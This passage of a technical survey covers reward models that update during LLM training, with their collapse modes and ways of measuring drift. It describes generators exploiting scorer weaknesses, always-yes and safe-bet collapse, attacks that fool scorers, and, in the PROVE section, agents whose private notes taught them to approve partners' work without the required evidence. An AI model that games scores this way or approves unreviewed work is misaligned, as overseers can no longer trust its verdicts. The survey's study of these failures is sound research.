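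At each step, PRIME's generator writes four responses to each prompt, and a program checks them against reference answers or, for code, tests. PRIME drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, which also keeps the scorer's labels balanced, much as the weighting does in Tango. It updates the scorer on the remaining responses, then trains the generator on both the scorer's token scores and the check's result. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding tests was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for training on the check alone.

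Cui and colleagues compared frozen and updated scorers more directly than the Tango team did. They first trained a scorer on 500,000 extra responses, then used it in two runs, updating it in only one. The frozen scorer was accurate at first but became worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones as the generator changed. The updated scorer became more accurate, and its generator did better on the training reward and the held-out tests.

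A third scorer did best, although it had not been trained in advance. It started as a copy of the generator's starting model, which was also the reference, so its first scores were all zero. Cui and colleagues suspect that it benefited from learning only from the current generator's responses. If so, recent data can be more useful than a large stock of older data from other models. Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, found that pooling old comparisons helped, but theirs all came from earlier versions of the same generator.

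PRIME may depend on scorer updates more than other designs do. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that scorers based on probability ratios can generalise worse to new kinds of output than ordinary scorers, perhaps because they rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. PRIME also used no KL penalty, so only the scorer's updates and the answer check limited how far the generator could exploit such features.

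### A critic that looks for faults

Many tasks have no single correct answer to compare with. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a program can face an unlimited number of inputs. In principle an output is correct only if it passes every possible check, so its weakest point decides the matter. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, train a critic to find that point. The method works in rounds:

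1. The generator writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. For each output, the critic names a likely fault, such as a false claim or an input that will break the program.
3. An external validator decides whether the fault is real.
4. If it is, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. If it isn't, the rewards are reversed.
5. Both models train on the validator's decisions.

For biographies, the validator first confirms that the disputed claim appears in the text, so the critic can't invent one, and then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For code, it runs the critic's input through both the new program and a reference solution and compares the outputs. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed the original tests. In one of the two coding experiments, that model was also the generator's starting point, so the reference solutions and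 the generator's programs could have shared mistakes. Using GPT-4o's solutions instead hardly changed the average result (56.5% compared with 56.6%).

The critic therefore only selects what to check, and the validator sets the reward. A poor critic lets faults through, but it can't make the validator penalize a correct output. The method also needs fewer checks than one that checks every claim. On eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, 88.9% of claims were correct after about 77,000 checks, compared with 86.7% after about 439,000 when every claim was checked.

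The advantage of updating the critic is less clear. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the generator solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with a frozen critic and 93.3% after training with an updated one. The last two results differ by only two problems. The critics' tests differed more. Over three rounds, the share of test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the frozen critic but stayed above 39% for the updated one. The frozen critic had begun to produce small variations on its earlier tests.

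On biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic came out slightly ahead on the main measure.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |
| Updated critic, random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |

Wu and colleagues argue that the share of correct claims with the frozen critic is misleading because the generator raised it partly by claiming less. The counts support this, since the generator made about four more correct claims per biography with the updated critic than with the frozen one, and one more incorrect claim. Which critic is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. The 0.8-point difference in the share of correct claims is too small to matter, because the standard deviation across three repeats of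 the full method was 1.6 points.

### An external check in every loop

The four designs gain different amounts from updating the scorer, and the comparisons with frozen scorers vary a good deal in quality.

| Design | What labels the scorer | How often it updates | Result with a frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | A rule picks the positives, and an assistant writes the negatives | Every step | Collapse on both generators |
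| RL Tango | Agreement with the answer check | Once per three generator steps | Worse than no verifier, on a toy task |
| PRIME | The answer check, or tests for code | Every step | Falling scorer accuracy and a weaker generator |
| RLAC | The validator's decision on each fault | Every round | Two fewer problems solved on HumanEval, and about equal precision on biographies |

Only Cooper trains its generator entirely on a learned score, which may explain why only its run with a frozen scorer collapsed so badly. In Tango and PRIME, the answer check also rewards the generator directly, and in RLAC the validator decides every reward. These designs limit the damage a bad scorer can do, which makes them easier tests of whether the generator and scorer can safely adapt to each other.

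All four include an external check in the training loop. When the scorer overrates an output, a reference answer, a test or a Wikipedia article can reveal the error before it spreads. In Cooper the correction is indirect, because the overrated output itself never becomes a negative example. The experiments support updating a scorer over freezing it when such a check is available, but they don't show that co-adaptation, in which each model changes in response to the other, is safe without one.

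RLAC's run with a random validator comes closest to testing this. When random decisions replaced real ones, the critic and the generator both kept training, but the share of correct claims ended slightly below its starting point, so updating alone did not help. However, random labels contain no pattern for the generator to exploit. Labels from another language model or from the scorer's own earlier verdicts would have consistent errors, which both models could learn. None of the four studies tested such labels.

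Most pipelines fall between these extremes and check only some of their outputs. Reddy M and Karmakar, for example, refitted their code scorer on test results from a tenth of recent outputs. The generator trained with this scorer finished far ahead of the one trained with a frozen scorer, but well below the peak that the frozen-scorer run had reached earlier.

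## One model as both generator and scorer

Cooper and RL Tango keep a separate scorer up to date, which requires training and running a second model alongside the generator. Many newer systems use one model for both jobs. For example, the software team's generator would write eight patches and then, given a second prompt, judge whether each one fixes the bug.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, helped establish the idea of training a model on its own evaluations. *SPARK* (2025) later used reinforcement learning to teach one model to solve problems, judge solutions and improve them, without a separate reward model.

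*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical reasons for sharing the weights. There is no second model to run during training, and the method works even when no stronger model is available as a judge. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scorer can be trained on whatever the generator has just written, which keeps its training data on-policy. The model did worse on all three of the paper's coding tests when solutions collected before training were used instead.

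A model can also get better results by judging its own outputs. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues. The first patch fixed 26.3% of the issues. When the model scored each patch separately and picked the best, this rose to 28.3%. When it compared patches in pairs instead, it fixed 33.3%.

The model's weights stayed fixed in that test. Sharing weights during training is the riskiest form of the loop, because every update to the generator also changes the scorer.

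### Two ways to raise a score

Dash and colleagues give two reasons why a model that trains on its own scores can go wrong. One is that the generator and the scorer have the same blind spots. If the model wrongly believes that a function returns a sorted list, it may write a patch that relies on this and then approve the patch. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions to a coding problem, although only four were correct.

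The other reason follows from the product rule. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y, and r(y) the score that y receives. The average score is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all outputs. With a separate scorer, training the generator changes only p. With shared weights it can change both, so for a small update

change in average score = Σ r(y) × change in p(y) + Σ p(y) × change in r(y)

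The first sum is positive when the generator produces high-scoring outputs more often, and the second is positive when the scorer gives higher scores than before to the outputs the generator already produces.

Suppose 30% of the team's patches work, and the scorer gives 0.9 to working patches and 0.2 to broken ones. The average score is 0.41. If the share of working patches rises to 40%, the average becomes 0.48. It also becomes 0.48 if the patches stay the same and the scorer starts giving broken ones 0.3.

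Many training methods treat the score as a constant when calculating an update, which removes the second sum. The scorer can still become more lenient as a side effect, because the update changes the weights it shares with the generator. GRPO cancels out an equal rise in every score, but the generator can't learn from a scorer that approves everything.

Dash and colleagues tested this on Cohere's Command R7B. The model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each of its responses, and more yeses meant a higher reward. They measured its accuracy on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Without safeguards, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the reward rose, a pattern they call always-yes collapse.

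They then added several safeguards. The model also trained as a scorer on examples with known labels and on its own confident judgements of recent responses. A penalty discouraged yes votes on responses that had failed part of the checklist, and the model answered each question eight times to reduce noise. Accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, but this run was only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so it doesn't show that the safeguards prevent collapse in longer training. The known labels also gave the loop an external check.

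A separate 20-billion-parameter scorer did better, raising accuracy to 82.4% after 200 steps. When the separate scorer was a frozen copy of the starting model, accuracy stayed at 73.8%, so the gain depended heavily on the larger model's better scoring and not just on separating the scorer from the generator.

### Exploiting a scorer and rewriting it

Accuracy can drop because the generator exploited weaknesses in the scorer or because it changed the scorer, and the drop alone doesn't show which happened. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the two effects in a model that draws images and judges whether they match a prompt. They trained one version against a frozen copy of the scorer and another against a scorer that shared the generator's changing weights, with five runs of each. In both versions they treated the score as a fixed number.

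| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a test of following prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench, a second such test | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's chance of ranking a good image above a bad one, at the end | 81% | 63% |

The judge started at 81% on a fixed set of images in both versions. Sharing the weights therefore damaged the judge, even though nothing in the training rewarded leniency. But most of the loss on the two benchmarks also occurred with the frozen judge, so much of it came from the generator exploiting weaknesses the judge already had.

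Freezing the judge also left it out of date. As the generator changed, the correlation between the judge's scores and those of a panel of independent image scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried retraining the judge on new images that it had labelled itself, a case that the experiments with separate scorers did not cover. Each retraining helped briefly, but the best correlation after retraining fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

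Their fix keeps a frozen copy of the judge and has the outside panel score one image in 16. It did better on both benchmarks than a comparable method in which the panel scored every image.

### Safe bets and empty solutions

Real test results can be used to label both a model's solutions and its judgements of them, which makes it hard for the model to collapse into approving every solution. Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and still had to guard against two other kinds of collapse.

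Their model writes four solutions to a coding problem, then compares them in pairs and gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1. The tests supply the true label y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The model's reward for each score is

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| is at most 0.2, and otherwise 0

**Safe Bet Collapse** occurs without the 0.2 limit because a score of 0.5 then earns a reward of 0.5 whether or not the solution is correct. If half the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which, no other score earns more on average. The model therefore learns to give every solution about 0.5, which is useless for choosing between them. With the limit, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so the model has to give scores closer to 0 or 1.

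This fix encourages overconfidence. If the model estimates a 70% chance that a solution is correct, a score of 0.7 earns no reward, while a score of 1 earns an average reward of 0.7.

The **Empty Solution Loop** can start when the scorer trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong. Empty or trivially wrong programs are easy to recognise, so the scorer earns high rewards for judging them, and the generator may begin to produce them. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the scorer only on pairs with at least one correct solution. As a result, the scorer never trains on problems where every solution fails. Cooper has the same weakness.

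The complete method raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on test results. When the trained model chose among 16 of its own solutions, it beat a version trained to score solutions one at a time by 6.5 to 7.3 points. Every version produced eight outputs per problem in training, counting both solutions and judgements. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much either fix contributed, but they show that one set of weights can learn both jobs when tests supply the labels.

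### Drift in a single adapter

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, published a less encouraging result in October 2026. They adapted SPARK to programming, using Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. They froze its original weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% of the total. Each round went as follows:

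1. The model wrote four to eight programs for each of 311 short Python problems from a set called MBPP.
2. A sandbox ran each program's tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, less a penalty for errors and timeouts.
3. GRPO trained the adapter on these rewards. The comparison run, which learned only from test results, ended its round here.
4. The main run also trained the same adapter on examples made from those programs. Some examples gave the model a failed program with its error message and a correct program to imitate. Others asked it to choose the better of two programs, with a twentieth of the weight.

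| | Before training | Tests only, round 5 | Shared adapter, round 5 | Shared adapter, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in training | – | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| 100 held-out MBPP problems | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| KL divergence | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Average tokens per program in training | – | about 180 | 95 | 86 |

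At round 5, the shared adapter's KL divergence was about 34 times that of the tests-only run, despite a stronger KL penalty. Between the first and last rounds, its programs shrank from 185 tokens to 86 and its training pass rate rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score fell below its starting point. The tests-only run's pass rate also rose, and its HumanEval score peaked at 81.6% in round 4 before returning to the baseline.

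Batjargal and Tomuro think the different tasks pulled the adapter in different directions. A full program and a one-letter choice between two programs have little in common, and training on the short choices may have made the programs shorter. The repair examples could also have shortened them. These examples used the benchmark's reference solution when none of the model's own programs passed, and the model may have picked up its concise style. The extra training didn't improve repair, since the model fixed 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

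These results come from one run of each method on one small model. The HumanEval gap at round 5 is about four problems out of 164, which could be chance. The differences in KL divergence and length are much larger, but the main run trained for more steps than any control run, so extra training could explain part of the drift.

The generator's reward always came from running real tests, and the model's own judgements never affected it, so a lenient scorer can't have caused the drift. The experiment instead suggests that when the two jobs share weights, learning one can interfere with the other. Singh and colleagues avoided this with a model of similar size, but they trained its judgements by reinforcement learning, whereas Batjargal and Tomuro had their model imitate supplied answers. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving each job its own adapter on the same base model. That would keep most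 of the memory saving, but they know of no test of it for code.

### Majority votes in place of labels

When a team has no tests or reference answers to train on, a model can label its own answers to short-answer questions by majority vote. It answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and gets a reward for each answer that matches. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is based on this method.

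Suppose the true answer to a question is 12. Of ten attempts, four give 15, one gives 12 and five each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 15, so the label is wrong. Five of the ten rewards are still right, because the five scattered answers correctly get no reward. Training then makes 15 more common. Once nine attempts give 15 and one gives 12, all ten rewards are wrong.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap. In a TTRL run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the answers became more alike, but the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

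Their method has the same model check the winning answer:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question and takes a vote.
2. It then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the winning answer. If it doesn't approve more than half, the question is dropped from training.
3. It trains as a scorer to call the winning answer correct and the least common answer incorrect, with equal numbers of each.
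4. Where it judged a solution wrong, it tries to write a better one.
5. All these tasks update the same weights.

On three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL on the first attempt, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher after the model had checked and revised its answers. More than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scorer went from catching about 22% of wrong answers to nearly 50%, while rejecting only about 5% of correct ones.

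Freezing the scorer removed nearly all of the method's gain over TTRL. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average first-attempt accuracy across four tests was 36.9% with the full method, 33.4% with a frozen scorer and 33.1% with TTRL.

The scorer can also fail by rejecting everything, as RL Tango's verifier did at first. Pan and colleagues combined voting with an earlier method that didn't balance correct and incorrect examples. The scorer soon rejected nearly every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. They attribute CoVerRL's stability to its balanced examples and its use of GRPO, but the comparison changed both at once.

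### Checking only where it helps

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that a model's judgement is most useful when its votes are split. For questions with little agreement, checking the candidate answers improved the labels by up to about five points over voting alone. With moderate agreement it made almost no difference. Their method therefore depends on the winning answer's share of the votes:

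- **At least 60%:** the method accepts the winning answer and uses it to train the scorer. Correct solutions of unusual length earn a small bonus, which keeps the model from settling on one way of answering.
- **From 40% to 60%:** it accepts the winning answer without a check.
- **Below 40%:** the scorer checks the five most common answers, eight times each. Among those it approves more than half the time, the method takes the one with the most votes. If the scorer approves none, the model doesn't train on the question.

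A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six tests, compared with 32.7% for TTRL and 45.6% for training on true answers. When Li and colleagues froze the scorer, accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, was 9.8% instead of 18.2%, and results on their other tests were also worse. The frozen scorer's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the updated scorer's fell.

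Besides the scorer, keeping the answers varied accounted for a good part of the gain, since removing just the length bonus lowered the AIME result to 13.5%.

### When wrong labels cancel out

These successes seem to conflict with the failures of Soft-SVeRL's unprotected run and of the image judge that labelled its own data, since all of these models trained partly on their own judgments. The results probably differed depending on whether a model's mistakes followed a pattern across questions.

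*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measures how votes change a model's weights. Each training step adds up the changes from hundreds of questions. If the vote wrongly picks 15 on one question and 7 on another, the two mistakes push the weights in unrelated directions. Over 256 questions, equal-sized pushes in unrelated directions add up to about 16 times a single push (the square root of 256), while pushes in the same direction add up to 256 times that push.

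One study compared the updates from votes with the updates from true answers, using the same responses from five models. After a correction for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction to within the margin of error. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction. Flipping the same share by a single rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones changed it greatly. A lenient scorer also errs in a consistent way on every question, so a larger batch can't average out the error.

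The result applies to single updates, and small differences can build up over many steps. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on true answers still finished ahead. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines how training on votes can eventually collapse, with the reward approaching its maximum while accuracy falls. The model often ends up giving the same answer to every problem. In Ding's mathematical model, the problems share weights, so a small push towards one answer can spread to many problems, whose votes then strengthen it. Removing the shared direction of change from a small Transformer prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

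Pan et al. and Li et al. both interfere with this process. Their scorers reject some wrong answers that the votes favoured, and Li et al. also use a bonus that keeps the solutions varied. But both groups trained for only one or two passes over their problems, so their results don't rule out a later collapse.

The difference in labels also helps explain why updating the scorer worked for them, while the benefit faded for Chen and Pan. Agreement among many separate solutions is evidence about the answer, so the scorer can learn from it even though the agreed answer is sometimes wrong. The image judge learned only from its own verdicts, which gave it no new information about its mistakes.

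Voting won't help the software team much, because two correct patches rarely contain the same code. The team would have to run the patches and compare what they do, or let the model judge them directly and risk lenient scores.

### Learning to approve without checking

A scorer can become lenient even when its weights don't change. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents that ran on the same model and reviewed each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, an agent did its own task, exchanged messages with its partner and then accepted or rejected the partner's answer. It was allowed to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. The logs were thousands of characters long, but each agent could send only about 1,000, so the rule always required a rejection.

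After each verdict, the agents learned whether it matched the truth. A match earned 10 points. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, then

- accepting earns 10p on average
- rejecting earns 10(1 − p)

When p is above one half, breaking the rule by accepting without evidence therefore earns more points on average than rejecting, and the advantage grows as the agents get better at their tasks. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

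A penalty for accepting bad work doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Accepting without evidence still pays when

p > (2 + λ) / (4 + λ)

Rejection would be the better choice only if λ were above about 11 at p = 0.87, or above 36 at p = 0.95.

The agents, which ran on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, followed the rule in the first episode. By the sixth, every agent had broken it at least once. The change came through private notes that they carried from one episode to the next, while their weights stayed the same, so checking only the weights would not have detected the drift. After feedback that a rejection had been wrong, 78% of the notes loosened the rule. After 72% of those looser notes, the agent accepted without the log in the next episode. Over the ten episodes, both agents accepted without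 the log 65% of the time.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model with rewards for following the rule. With the log, it earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, while without the log it earned 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting. The agents still saw the old feedback during each episode, but after 12 updates, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes. Their success rate on their own tasks hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

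Here too, training for one job could harm the other. When Luo and colleagues trained only the agents' reviewing, task success fell from 85.8% to 80.8% over four updates. When they also rewarded the agents' work on their own tasks, task success was 86.7%.

The new rewards stop an agent from accepting work without the log, but they give it only a weak reason to read the log carefully. An agent that accepts everything once the log arrives still gets an average reward of 0.74 when 87% of the work is correct. In a second setting, where the agents could send complete logs, the reported totals imply that the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work. The untrained agents had accepted 18 of 26.

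## Measuring drift and limiting it

A scorer can drift while it still fits its own training data well. Suppose the software team's scorer is accurate except on patches that retry a failed operation, whose chance of success it overestimates by 0.5. If these patches make up 1% of the training data, its average error on that data is only 0.005. If the generator then learns to write them 40% of the time, the average error on the generator's patches is 0.2, even though neither the scorer nor its training data has changed.

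*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a general bound of this kind on the gap between the average score and the average true quality. The bound depends on the scorer's error on its training data and on a factor that grows as the generator's output moves away from that data. It doesn't cover kinds of output missing from the training data, so the team has to test the scorer on the generator's current output.

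### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error compares scores with success rates. The team sorts its patches into groups by score, often ten groups of equal width, and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of patches in the group) × |average score − pass rate|

The Brier score compares each score with its own result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (score − result)²

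Zero is perfect for both. Suppose the scorer gives only three different scores, and the team tests 1,000 patches a month.

| Score | Patches last month | Passed | Patches this month | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| 0.5 | 300 | 150 (50%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 600 | 360 (60%) |

The calibration error rises from zero last month to 0.21 this month (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3). The Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 the team would get by scoring every patch 0.5. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.71, even though half the patches passed each month.

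Agnihotri and Kapoor report calibration error but don't use it to decide which scorer is better, because a perfectly calibrated scorer can still be useless. They use the Brier score and a similar measure instead, which also reward a scorer for telling good outputs from bad.

Errors within a group can cancel out. If half of the patches with a score of 0.5 pass 80% of the time and the other half pass 20% of the time, the group looks perfectly calibrated. The team should therefore repeat the calculation for each kind of patch, such as long and short ones.

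### Good ranking with bad calibration

A scorer can rank outputs accurately even after its calibration has failed. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, the scorer overestimated the generator's success rate but still scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time. They had fitted its probabilities to answers of mixed difficulty, and the fit was poor on the hard problems, where 83% of the answers were wrong. They suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers. In a separate test on code, a refit of that size reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

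Shum and colleagues found a larger difference between the effects on ranking and calibration when they varied the ratio of passing to failing attempts in their scorer's training data. When the ratio went from 2:1 to 1:8, the chance of ranking a success above a failure fell only from 80.5% to 77.8%, and the share of issues solved by picking the highest-scored of 32 attempts fell from 62.0% to 60.2%, but the calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349. Training mostly on failures probably lowered all the scores without changing their order much.

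A better-calibrated scorer doesn't necessarily train a better generator. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their scorer with another built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Theirs had about half the calibration error on the generator's own answers (0.074 compared with 0.141), but the generators trained on the two scorers reached 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH-500, a statistically insignificant difference. Their training method cancels out any error shared by all the answers to a question, and in 57% of the groups of answers to the same question, the answers were all right or all wrong, which left little to learn from either scorer.

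### What to record and compare

The team saves each score when the scorer produces it and compares it with the result later. If the team recalculated scores after retraining, the scorer might already have learned from those results and would look more accurate than it was. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends keeping the prompts, thresholds and scaling rules with each version of the scorer, because changing any of them changes the reward. The comparison covers only outputs that have results, so including ones the scorer rejected requires letting some through at random.

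Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. With 200 patches spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated scorer would show a calibration error of about 0.07 by chance, compared with about 0.007 with 20,000 patches. The team should therefore compare months with similar numbers of patches.

Each month, engineers examine a random sample of patches and keep their verdicts out of the training data. If the team repeatedly uses the same sample to decide which scorer to keep, as Optimas does with its 20 validation examples, the sample starts to influence the system and the team needs a new one. A random sample of 100 patches has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one patch in 100. The team can look for rare faults by adding patches with unusually high scores, as long as it reports them separately from the random ones.

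Suppose patches averaged 0.50 last month and average 0.71 this month under a retrained scorer. The team can find the source of the rise by rescoring this month's patches with a frozen copy of last month's scorer. If the old scorer also gives an average of 0.71, the rise comes from the generator, which is writing more of what both scorers rate highly. If it gives 0.52, retraining has made the scorer give higher scores to the same patches. Neither result shows whether the patches are better.

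A scorer trained on different data can reveal errors that both versions share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how different it has to be. For each of three tasks at each of three sizes, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained models five times each, producing 25 scorers. The scorers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But scorers from a different pretraining run rated one scorer's top-rated outputs much lower than scorers from the same run did.

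Training a judge on the same preference data as the scorers also hides errors. A larger judge trained this way detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on that data. A comparison scorer should therefore differ from the scorers it checks in both pretraining and preference labels.

The team can track answer length, diversity and KL divergence without labels, but these measures need interpretation. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, average answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056. The extra length was probably useful rather than padding, because training on the answer key produced almost the same growth, to 1,049. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes a more direct test, in which a team changes an output's formatting and its content separately. If changing the formatting affects the score more than changing the content does, the scorer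 is relying on appearance.

| Measurement | Drift it can catch | Drift it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores recorded before results | Overconfidence on current outputs | Faulty tests, and outputs with no result |
| Reserved sample | Mistakes that the tests and the scorer share | Rare faults, and mistakes the engineers also make |
| Last month's scorer | A new scorer that has become more generous | Errors in both versions |
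| Independently trained scorer | Errors from one scorer's data or pretraining | Errors that every scorer has |
| Length, diversity and KL divergence | Changes in style and loss of variety | Tricks that barely affect these figures |

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An ensemble combines the scores of several scorers, so that one scorer's mistake has less effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the scorers have no systematic bias, the gap between the result of training on n of them and the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, training converges on the biased result instead. If half of the variance in each scorer's error is common to all of them, using five scorers reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than 50%.

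Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models. Bradley-Terry scores from different models have no common zero, so the median or lowest of the five scores could depend on arbitrary offsets between the models. To prevent this, they added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

They then used the largest scorers to choose the best of several summaries and compared the choices with ordinary ones from the same generator. The choices of a single scorer won 85.3% of the time. An ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and one that differed in pretraining won 90%. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was also rarest with separately pretrained scorers, but every member of the ensemble still rewarded certain habits:

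- Answers from a helpful assistant took the form of a list about half the time, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

All five scorers had learned a slight preference for such features and extended it to outputs far from their training data. Because their scores agreed, the ensemble showed no uncertainty.

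*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later found the same limit when it trained a generator on judgements from one model and from several. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell.

Ensembles also take more compute to run, because every scorer has to rate every output. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several scorers into one. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that this makes scorers more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. But Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had tried it only on scorers with the same pretraining, whose errors are the most alike. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the weights of small scorers made little difference.

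### Penalties for disagreement

A team can also lower a score when the scorers disagree, by using the average minus λ times the standard deviation. Suppose five scorers all give one patch 1.0 and give a second patch 3.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Both patches average 1.0, but the second has a standard deviation of 1.0. With λ at 0.5, the first patch still scores 1.0 and the second drops to 0.5. A patch that all five scorers overrate equally gets no penalty, because the standard deviation of its scores is zero.

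Disagreement between scorers is a good warning only when it is large. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how one measure of disagreement correlated with quality, as judged by a larger gold scorer. On ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement would mostly have added noise. On answers designed to fool one of the two scorers, it was −0.70. This suggests sending outputs with very high disagreement to a person and ignoring small differences, though the experiment didn't test that rule. In Eisenstein and colleagues' selection tests, subtracting the standard deviation from the average score gave about the same results as using the average alone.

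### Limits on selection

Meta's cap on win rates was meant to limit how far training could optimize for a score. A team can also limit selection, either by generating fewer candidates or by not always choosing the highest-scoring one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies two ways to make this selection less strict.

Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If three patches score 1, 2 and 5 and λ is 0.5, the top patch is picked 74% of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-n would always pick it. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates around a chosen average and takes the one with the highest score. If scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for a given average score.

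Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, limits how strongly a pipeline selects outputs by score. It uses a set of outputs that have both a score and a measure of true quality, and finds the selection strength at which true quality peaks. They report that selection tuned this way clearly outperforms ordinary best-of-n. A team using HedgeTune needs trustworthy labels and has to repeat the tuning whenever the generator or scorer changes.

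The search relies on a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that, ranked by score, the top 0.1% of patches all work, the rest of the top 10% all fail, the rest of the top half all work, and the bottom half all fail. The best of 3 then works 61% of the time, the best of 50 works 5% of the time, and the best of 5,000 works 99% of the time, so quality rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if quality rises and then falls just once as the score increases. A team that isn't sure of this should measure quality at several values of n.

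### Retraining on attacks

Ensembles and selection limits leave each scorer's faults in place. Bukharin and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, instead search for the faults and train them away:

1. They train an attacking model to write answers that the target scorer rates above average and a second scorer rates very low.
2. They keep the answers on which the two scorers disagree most.
3. They pair each one with an ordinary answer that the target scorer rates well, and label the ordinary answer as the winner.
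4. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new scorer from scratch and attack it again.

The attacks worked on three leading scorers, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human judges checked 50 cases for each scorer and agreed that the attacking answer was worse in 79% to 100% of them. One scorer gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

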